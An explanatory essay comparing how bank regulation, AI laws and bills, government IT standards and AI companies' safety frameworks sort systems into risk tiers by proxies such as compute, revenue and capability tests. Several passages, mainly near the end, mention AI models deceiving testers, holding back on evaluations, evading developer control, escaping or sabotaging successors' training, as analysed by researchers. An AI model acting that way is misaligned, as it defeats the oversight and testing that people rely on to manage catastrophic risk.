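Supervisors may soon also have less information about banks below the cutoff. Banks with exposures above €200 billion have to publish their indicators even if they are too small for the sample. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculates that raising the threshold to €350 billion would cut the number of these banks by 60 percent. The change would save the exempted banks work without affecting any bank's score, but outsiders would find it harder to see which banks were approaching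 the cutoff.

### Shares of a growing total

If every bank in the sample doubled its business, every score would stay the same, although each failure could do far more damage. Leaving the cap aside, the scores always add up to 10,000, so a sample of 75 banks averages about 133. Jiron and colleagues found an average of 132 for 2013 to 2018. The average would be about the same whether the banking system was small and safe or too large for its economy.

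A bank's score is based on its share of the sample total, so it rises only if the bank grows relative to the others. A bank that stays the same size while the others shrink gets a higher score, although its failure would be no more damaging in itself. Correcting one bank's reporting error also changes every other bank's score, because it changes the total. Dam hazard classes don't depend on other dams in this way, and a dam moves to a higher class when people build houses below it even if the same happens below every other dam. A share-based score for AI developers, whom some people propose to designate as systemically important, would have the same weakness as the bank score, because it would not reflect growth across the whole industry.

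The committee heard this objection in 2011. It said shares made very different indicators comparable and kept scores from moving with the economic cycle. But banks complained that a relative score could cancel out their efforts to shrink, and the committee agreed to fix the sample totals for three years at a time. It later went back to yearly totals. The Basel Committee (2025) published that year's totals, calculated from end-2024 data, with its assessment.

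The United States applies a second method alongside the Basel one, and a bank has to meet the higher surcharge. The second method uses fixed coefficients instead of yearly totals, so sector-wide growth and inflation both raise scores. If Harbour Bank's score had a fixed denominator and its business grew only with inflation of 3 percent a year, it would reach bucket 3 after 12 years. This is probably one reason six US banks have higher surcharges at home than under the Basel method. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that Federal Reserve reforms could narrow the difference.

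Dividing each bank's business by the size of the world economy would largely avoid both problems. Scores would rise when banking as a whole outgrew the economy, and inflation alone would not change them.

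## AI laws and bills: what places a system or developer in a tier

Legislators who write AI laws, like bank supervisors, cannot determine in advance how much damage a failure would cause, so both use indirect measures. The Basel Committee uses thirteen indicators for banks, while most AI laws use one to three. A typical law on frontier models defines the disaster it is meant to prevent, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, but sorts developers by training compute, revenue or spending. Two government rules, a Canadian directive on automated decisions and an American standard for federal information systems, do sort systems by the harm they could cause, but both apply to systems whose use is already known.

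### The EU AI Act: a list of uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That is close to expected harm, but nobody has to calculate it to place a system in a tier. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It treats a system as "high-risk" if the system is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. A system is also high-risk if its use appears on a list that includes screening job applicants, marking exams, scoring borrowers and deciding who gets public benefits.

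Legislators weighed likelihood and severity when they wrote the list, and the European Commission must weigh both again if it adds a use. A company then only has to look up its product on the list. A hiring tool that ranks 20 applicants a year is in the same tier as one that ranks 20 million, although the second could do far more harm.

A company can keep its system out of the high-risk tier if the system performs only a minor task, such as sorting incoming documents, and so poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The developer of a high-risk system has to estimate its risks and reduce them, so probability mainly affects what the developer fixes rather than which systems are overseen.

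### The EU AI Act: general-purpose models

Classifying AI by use does not work for a model that can serve most of the listed uses, so the EU AI Act has a separate category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk by its consequences, which are either large effects on the EU market because of a model's reach, or harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread widely through products built on the model.

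The test for the category is different. A model belongs in it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations. A standard approximation gives the figure for a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. This total is above the European threshold but less than a fifth of the American laws' threshold of 10^26.

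A developer whose model is above the compute threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission considers factors such as test results and the number of users. It presumes that a model has a large reach once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. The Commission can also change the compute threshold as technology develops.

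Developers of models in this category must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Companies may sign the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. For each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, signatories must define a further set of measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They may add other measures, such as estimates of risk or of how the model tends to behave. If tiers do not suit a risk, they can use another criterion.

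The Code also requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, although they may do this in words or on a risk matrix rather than in figures. A company therefore uses its computing records to determine whether it is in the category, and capability tests to determine which tier its model has reached. It doesn't need to judge how likely a disaster is until it has done both.

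### Ebers's objection and the reply to it

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that much of the AI Act is not risk-based. In his view, a risk-based law would fit each duty to the likelihood and severity of harm, draw on evidence, and weigh a technology's benefits against its dangers. He considers the general-purpose category a particularly poor fit because its duties apply to a type of technology before anyone knows what people will use it for, and because the amount of computation used in training measures neither the likelihood nor the severity of harm.

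This is right as a description of the category. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations is not twice as dangerous as one trained with half as many, and a smaller model specialised in biology could be more dangerous than either.

The best reply to Ebers is that the compute threshold only selects which models must be examined. The assessment of likelihood and severity that Ebers wants comes afterwards, as one of the duties of the category. If it had to come first, a developer could avoid the duty to assess its model by not assessing it. Dams are also classified before they are inspected. Some dangers, such as theft of the model, also arise before anyone has chosen a use for it.

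The reply works only as long as compute selects roughly the right models. It gives no reason to prefer compute to a better indicator of harm, and it becomes weaker as the threshold automatically triggers more expensive duties. It also doesn't help a developer that has to pay for an assessment that finds nothing. In Europe, that developer can at least contest the presumption, but developers cannot contest the American threshold of 10^26 operations.

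### California, New York and Illinois

All three states have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has the most influential definition. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute substantially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of these things:

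- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law sorts companies only by training compute and revenue. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company will recognise and handle dangerous capabilities.

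New York's RAISE Act shows how easily the thresholds can change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries and covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Amendments agreed with the governor then adopted California's thresholds of 50 people and $500 million in revenue, although no new finding had shown that revenue was a better measure of danger than spending. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

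The Illinois law, SB 315, is similar. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits make the definition of "large" more important, because an audit costs a company more than publishing a document it has already written.

The words "foreseeable and material" make probability matter slightly in these laws, because a developer can ignore a far-fetched disaster, much as a dam engineer can ignore a contrived breach. The phrase helps determine what a developer must assess and report, but it doesn't affect the developer's tier. A company with $600 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold is in the upper tier even if everyone agrees that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

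The "single incident" rule, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also identifies in the state laws, leaves out harm that builds up gradually. Unlike a dam failure, harm from a widely used model may not happen as one event. Suppose criminals use a model to carry out 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each. The victims lose $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near $1 billion, so the total would not count as a catastrophe unless a court treated the frauds as one incident.

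### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill uses almost the same definition of harm and divides developers more finely. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would create three tiers, and each higher tier would also carry the duties of the ones below it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains the duties:

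| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly compliance audit |
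| Very large frontier developer | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether the safeguards are adequate |

Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the spending tests are meant to let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. In another part of the announcement, carried by Capitol Releases, he said that the bill would concentrate on the few companies with the most powerful models. The spending tests serve the aim of sparing smaller innovators well, but they are less suited to singling out the companies with the most powerful models, because a company must also pass the revenue test.

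Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have models with the same abilities, and each model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Each company has spent $12 billion on AI development in three years. Birch sells access to its model and has earned $6 billion, so it is in the top tier. Alder is still doing research and has earned $40 million from a few contracts. That is less than the $50 million needed for the middle tier, so Alder would not need a safety framework, audit or continuous assessment. A thief who stole either model could do the same harm with it. Alder is not a small innovator, and a test based on spending alone would have placed both companies in the top tier.

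The bill defines harm more carefully. It excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, and counts help with a weapon only if that help is not publicly available. Like the dam guideline, it therefore counts only the incremental consequence.

#### Weighing benefits against catastrophes

Probability enters the bill at the top tier. The outside body would have to judge whether a company's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. This is the comparison that Ebers finds missing from the European law. In its simplest form, the test is:

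(probability of benefits × their size) > (probability of catastrophe × its size)

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster costing $100 billion, and is almost certain to bring benefits worth $10 billion a year. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so the model easily passes a test that compares expected benefits with expected harm. The two would be equal if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10 a year, a risk few people would tolerate in a dam or a nuclear plant. The Bureau of Reclamation's guideline for dams does not allow more risk when a dam supplies more electricity.

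An outside body might reject such a crude calculation, and the bill does not prescribe one. But it would allow a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one, and a model may endanger people who do not benefit from it. The body would also need a probability estimate, which is the hardest part of the calculation to support with evidence. The tier does not depend on that estimate, so a company could not leave the top tier by producing a low one.

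The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", whichever tier its developer is in. The government could therefore stop Alder in an emergency, but it would be less likely to notice the danger in time because Alder would have no auditor or outside assessor.

#### Thresholds that can only rise

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years. The stated aim is to cover the developers whose activities present a catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, so in principle the reviews would keep the thresholds in line with the potential consequences. However, the original bill authorises the Under Secretary only to raise the thresholds.

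This is a problem if engineers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. Suppose the amount needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once took 10^26 operations with:

10^26 ÷ (2 × 2 × 2) = 1.25 × 10^25 operations

The new model would be as capable as the old one but far below the threshold, which the Under Secretary could not lower. Defenders might have caught up by then, so the same ability might do less harm. If they had not, Congress would have to pass another law.

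### The bills in December 2026

The original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Congress was moving slowly on AI generally. Saxena reported in mid-September that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). According to her statement on Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

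Two stronger proposals have since appeared. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three as they stood on 4 December, when none was law:

| Bill | Who checks the models | Power over release |
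|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |

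The choice of threshold matters much more in a licensing law than in a disclosure law. If a disclosure law misses a dangerous model, the public lacks a document, whereas the same mistake in a licensing law lets the developer release the model without the approval its competitors need. A licensing law that covers a harmless model by mistake may also make people wait months for something useful. A crude proxy is therefore easier to justify for reporting duties than for approval.

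The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the inputs to their development. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but only if it poses "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Likelihood therefore matters for the emergency power, as it does for the most urgent dam repairs.

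None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have displaced much of what California, New York and Illinois require, and so would a Senate draft described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Even if Congress acts, a developer's tier may therefore still depend on state as well as federal law.

### Harm in the definition, size in the test

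The enacted laws and the original FRONTIER Act share a structure, although they differ in what they ask of developers:

| Law or bill | Harm it names | What assigns the tier | Where probability enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | The use is on a list or in a regulated product | Writing the list; managing each system's risks |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Large effects on the EU market or society | Leading capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Assessing the model after it is in the tier |
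| State laws | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 10^26 operations, then revenue above $500 million | Only "foreseeable and material" risks count |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The same | 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending | Weighing risks against benefits in the top tier |

None of the tests for frontier models is based on how many people a particular model could harm. This makes practical sense, because a company knows how much computation it has used and how much money it has earned, and a court can check both. Two honest experts could disagree by a factor of a thousand about the worst harm a model might do, and a company facing an expensive duty would hire the one with the lower estimate.

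The drawback of revenue thresholds is that a company's tier can change when the danger does not. Alder would move up a tier by signing an $11 million contract. A merger between two software firms could push a small AI laboratory over a threshold overnight. Revenue is perhaps best understood as a measure of who can afford to carry out the duties. It may also partly indicate how many people use a model, but it cannot replace an estimate of what would happen if the model failed.

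### Canada's directive: a score with a discount

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people, such as whether to grant a permit. It sets four impact levels according to how serious and how lasting the effects on people's rights, health, economic interests or environment would be:

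| Level | Effects of the decision | Share of the maximum score | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | Up to 25% | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | 26–50% | The system may decide alone |
| III | High; hard to reverse and continuing | 51–75% | A person |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and permanent | 76–100% | A person, and the Treasury Board must approve the system |

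A department finds the level by completing the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a questionnaire that assigns points to each answer. Many questions are about consequences, such as how long the effects would last and whether the people affected are vulnerable. Others are about things that make mistakes more likely or harder to notice, such as an algorithm that is difficult to explain. The score therefore reflects more than the harm a failure would cause, although the department doesn't estimate a yearly chance of failure.

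The questionnaire also awards points for safeguards, such as consulting outside experts, testing the data for bias and giving people a way to appeal. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the available safeguard points, it may take 15 percent off its impact score:

final score = impact score × 0.85

The discount can lower a system by at most one level, and only if its score is near a boundary. A system that scores 58 percent drops to 49.3 percent and moves from level III to level II, but one that scores 60 percent drops to 51 percent and stays in level III. A system with the maximum score still scores 85 percent after the discount, so safeguards cannot move the highest-scoring systems out of level IV.

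This is a compromise between FEMA's refusal to count evacuation plans and the generous credit that the medical software standard gives to external safeguards. It still creates an awkward incentive, because a department that has earned the discount may no longer need the human decision-maker, who is one of the strongest safeguards against a wrong decision.

### FIPS 199: the worst of three answers

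FIPS 199, a standard that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2004, applies to information systems in federal agencies, except those for national security. An agency considers three ways in which security can fail: outsiders read information they should not see (confidentiality), somebody improperly changes or destroys it (integrity), or people cannot get at it when they need it (availability). For each, the agency chooses a level of potential impact:

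- Low: a limited adverse effect, such as minor financial loss or minor harm to people.
- Moderate: a serious effect, such as significant harm to people, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries.
- High: a severe or catastrophic effect, which can include deaths.

When an agency assigns an impact level under FIPS 199, it assumes that the failure happens. A separate risk assessment considers attackers and weak points, using the impact level as one of its inputs. FIPS 199 is therefore the closest equivalent in computing to a dam's hazard class.

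For each of three kinds of failure, a system takes the highest level assigned to any of its information. A companion standard, FIPS 200, then gives the whole system the highest of those three levels, so a single "high" makes the whole system high. That level determines the starting set of security controls. Canada's questionnaire adds points together instead, so low answers elsewhere can partly offset a very bad possible outcome. Taking the maximum is safer if a single terrible result matters more than several mild ones, but it also tends to put many systems in the upper levels.

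### One benefits system under both rules

Suppose a government agency uses an AI system that reads medical records, approves or refuses disability benefit claims, and sends the approved ones for payment. Suppose also that the agency applies both rules, although they belong to different countries.

Under FIPS 199, its officials might reach these judgements:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
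|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Payment details | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Published guidance | Not applicable | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The officials choose "low" for availability because staff could process claims by hand for a few days. The highest rating is moderate, so the system is in the moderate tier. If the officials thought a falsified record could deprive a seriously ill person of money for essential treatment, they would raise integrity to high, which would move the whole system to the high tier. Better locks or a more reliable server would not change the tier in either case.

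For the Canadian assessment, suppose the answers give 56 percent of the maximum score, because a refusal can leave a vulnerable person without income for months. The system is in level III, so an official has to make each final decision. The agency then adds bias tests, an appeals process and regular outside reviews, and earns 85 percent of the safeguard points:

56 × 0.85 = 47.6 percent

The system falls to level II and may refuse claims without human involvement. It would have stayed in level III if it had earned only 79 percent of the safeguard points.

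The two rules also cover different failures. Suppose the system wrongly refuses claims from people with a rare illness because its training data contained few of them. FIPS 199 is largely not designed to classify this kind of error, because nobody has stolen, altered or blocked any information. The Canadian questionnaire is designed to catch it, because its questions cover the effects of the decisions themselves. A regulator that adopted an impact scale for AI would have to decide whether "failure" includes harm from a system that runs exactly as its builders intended.

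The officials could answer both sets of questions because they knew the task, the records and the claimants. If the agency had bought a general-purpose model to run the system, the model's developer would have known none of this. The EU AI Act would classify the benefits system as high-risk because of its use, and would classify the model separately, mainly by its training compute.

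## AI company frameworks: capability thresholds in place of consequence

A developer does not know everyone who will use its general-purpose model or what they will use it for, but it can test what the model can do. The leading AI companies therefore sort their models by capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists twelve companies with such policies. These policies were voluntary at first, but California now requires large developers to publish one.

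### Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It addresses "catastrophic risk", Anthropic's term for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The definition has no figure for deaths or money. Anthropic chose not to adopt California's figures of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion, and deals with them in separate compliance documents. The nearest equivalent is a footnote about weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 300,000 times California's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

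The policy has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What puts a model over it |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | It can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use one |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | It can replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
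| Automated research | It can replace Anthropic's whole research staff at no more than five times the cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI |

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plan for CB-1 includes security against theft of the model, classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges), and rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers. It thinks the industry should have to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for CB-1 but does not guarantee it.

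The first version, from 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed Anthropic to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

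The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the decisions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", meaning how little Anthropic's models add to the danger from other companies' models. Marginal risk resembles the dam engineers' incremental consequence, but the comparison is too generous to the companies. A storm would flood the valley whatever the dam owner did, whereas other companies choose to release their models. If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own adds little. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant.

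### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific about harm. It concerns "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI (2026) stated in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

OpenAI tracks model capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the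 process.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives OpenAI's criteria for deciding which dangers get a threshold. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The plausibility criterion means that likelihood affects which dangers are listed, as it does in the EU AI Act. Because a danger must also be measurable, one that nobody knows how to test for gets no threshold, however much harm it could do. OpenAI puts areas that don't meet the criteria in a separate group for further research.

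Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, addresses "severe risks" from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. A model that reaches one could do severe harm unless the company takes further measures. The company plans security and deployment measures for these models, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes explicitly deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new levels but calls the governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

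### Capability and consequence compared

A capability threshold resembles a consequence tier because it depends on what a model could help someone do, so the company does not have to estimate how likely anyone is to use it that way. Anthropic can place a model at CB-1 without knowing how many people want to make a biological weapon.

Likelihood still plays some part. CB-1 refers to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and CB-2 to teams with millions of dollars. Far more people fit the first description, so a threshold that specifies who could do harm also roughly reflects how many people could. Google DeepMind's 2025 version went further and worded several levels in terms of additional expected harm.

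The larger difference from a consequence tier is that most of these thresholds leave out reach, meaning the people, systems and organisations a model can affect. If one company offers a model to 40 vetted laboratories and another offers an equally capable model to 100 million people, both models are at the same capability level.

This omission matters much less for weapons than for malfunctions. A single team could start a pandemic, so wide access mainly raises the chance that somebody tries. But if a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug, the number of patients harmed depends on whether it is used in one hospital or 5,000, and on whether it can change prescriptions itself. The model would get the same score on a test of medical knowledge in every case. Capability is therefore a better proxy for the consequences of deliberate misuse than for those of accidents.

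Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is an exception because it depends on how much people rely on a model and what it can access. The same model could be below the threshold as a public chatbot and above it inside an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors.

### Before safeguards, then after

All three companies base their thresholds on what a model can do without safeguards, much as sprinklers do not lower the category of a nuclear building. Because a refusal during testing could be mistaken for a lack of ability, OpenAI's framework calls for tests on a version that rarely refuses. Anthropic runs many of its tests on a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

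Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. They therefore have the same capability level but different safeguards, which determine who may use each. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

The decision to release a model does take safeguards into account. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risk that remains after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. These reports also consider probability. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the "expected harm" from known misalignment is low and that certain catastrophes are "likely to be mitigated". Dam agencies also classify first and estimate likelihood later, but an AI company both classifies its own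 model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The biology decisions of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on testing that accompanied the model on 1 September, shows how a company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Three automated tests addressed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Result Anthropic considers notable |
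|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by suppliers | Met every criterion for 1 virus in 10 | All 10, by at least one method |

Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the CB-1 threshold and treated it as if it had. The protections were already in place because Anthropic had treated earlier models the same way.

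CB-2 was harder to judge. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had to work out how RNA sequences behaved from a small set of measurements, and then design better sequences. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for this work, and the model matched the best of them. But Anthropic regards automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient", and gave more weight to what happened when people worked with the model.

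Experts in biological defence tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. In a separate exercise, biologists paired with AI experts had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an engineered fungus. Three teams had general microbiologists and two had specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

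That result suggests the model can replace some expertise. However, the specialists were not necessarily world-leading, and the task was to defend a crop rather than build a weapon. Anthropic decided Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, because it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreported the literature and presented guesses as firm figures. Catching these mistakes took an expert. The company held this view "with some uncertainty" and kept the expanded biological safeguards it had introduced with Mythos 5.

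Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same result, CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 the expanded safeguards, which its predecessor, Opus 5, had not had, even though no model had crossed a new threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* uses the earlier case of Mythos 5 to argue that companies make many of their real decisions between thresholds. It proposes adding warning levels there, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model has removed.

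The result also depended on a recent change to the threshold for novel weapons, which until May 2026 referred more broadly to significant help for threat actors. The new wording is about replacing scarce experts. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that it is strictly harder to meet and treats expertise as the only obstacle that counts. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which could have been enough to cross the old threshold. Anthropic said it made the change because the new wording better fits the threat it is worried about. That may be correct, but a company that can redefine a threshold as its models approach it has a conflict of interest, even if it publishes every change.

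### Whether anyone would notice in time

Researchers at MIRI object that this approach assumes a mistake would be survivable. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody could learn from losing control of an AI more capable than humanity. A company has to train a model before testing it. If the model could already deceive its testers or escape, the company might learn that the model had crossed a threshold only when it was too late to add safeguards.

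Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, also writing for MIRI, argue in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024) that tests can establish a minimum for what a model can do, but not a maximum. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it. If a model fails, the testers may have used the wrong prompts or tools, or the model may have held back.

Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes existential threats, so the company does not assume that the harm is bounded. The companies' best answer on timing is that they act before they are sure. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and treats doubtful cases as CB-1. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. If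 doubt is enough to trigger stronger safeguards, a company does not need a proven maximum.

This answers the objection fairly well if abilities grow gradually, but poorly if they jump. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its November model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. But he doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden change, and asks what result would have been high enough to cross the threshold.

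It can be hard to agree on whether AI has crossed the threshold for automated research. One test is whether AI has helped double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. If progress had been ninefold a year, it would have to reach 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and it now excludes cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagrees. METR's estimate does not settle the matter, because the threshold is based on how fast AI capabilities improve, and faster research does not necessarily double that pace. An expected doubling is also enough to cross the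 threshold, which leaves more room for disagreement than requiring an observed one.

### What the tests measure

Another objection is that capability tests do not measure catastrophic risk at all. For a weapon, the chance of a catastrophe in a year is roughly:

(attempts a year) × (chance that an attempt succeeds)

Suppose there is one serious attempt to cause a catastrophe every ten years, and the model would raise its chance of success from 1 to 3 percent. Without safeguards, the yearly chance of catastrophe rises from 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003. If safeguards stop nine in ten attackers from getting the model's help, the average chance of success is 1.2 percent, and the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.0012. A capability test helps estimate the rise from 1 to 3 percent, but only indirectly, since a virology score does not show whether somebody could grow a virus in a real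 laboratory. The test does not measure the number of attempts or the strength of the safeguards.

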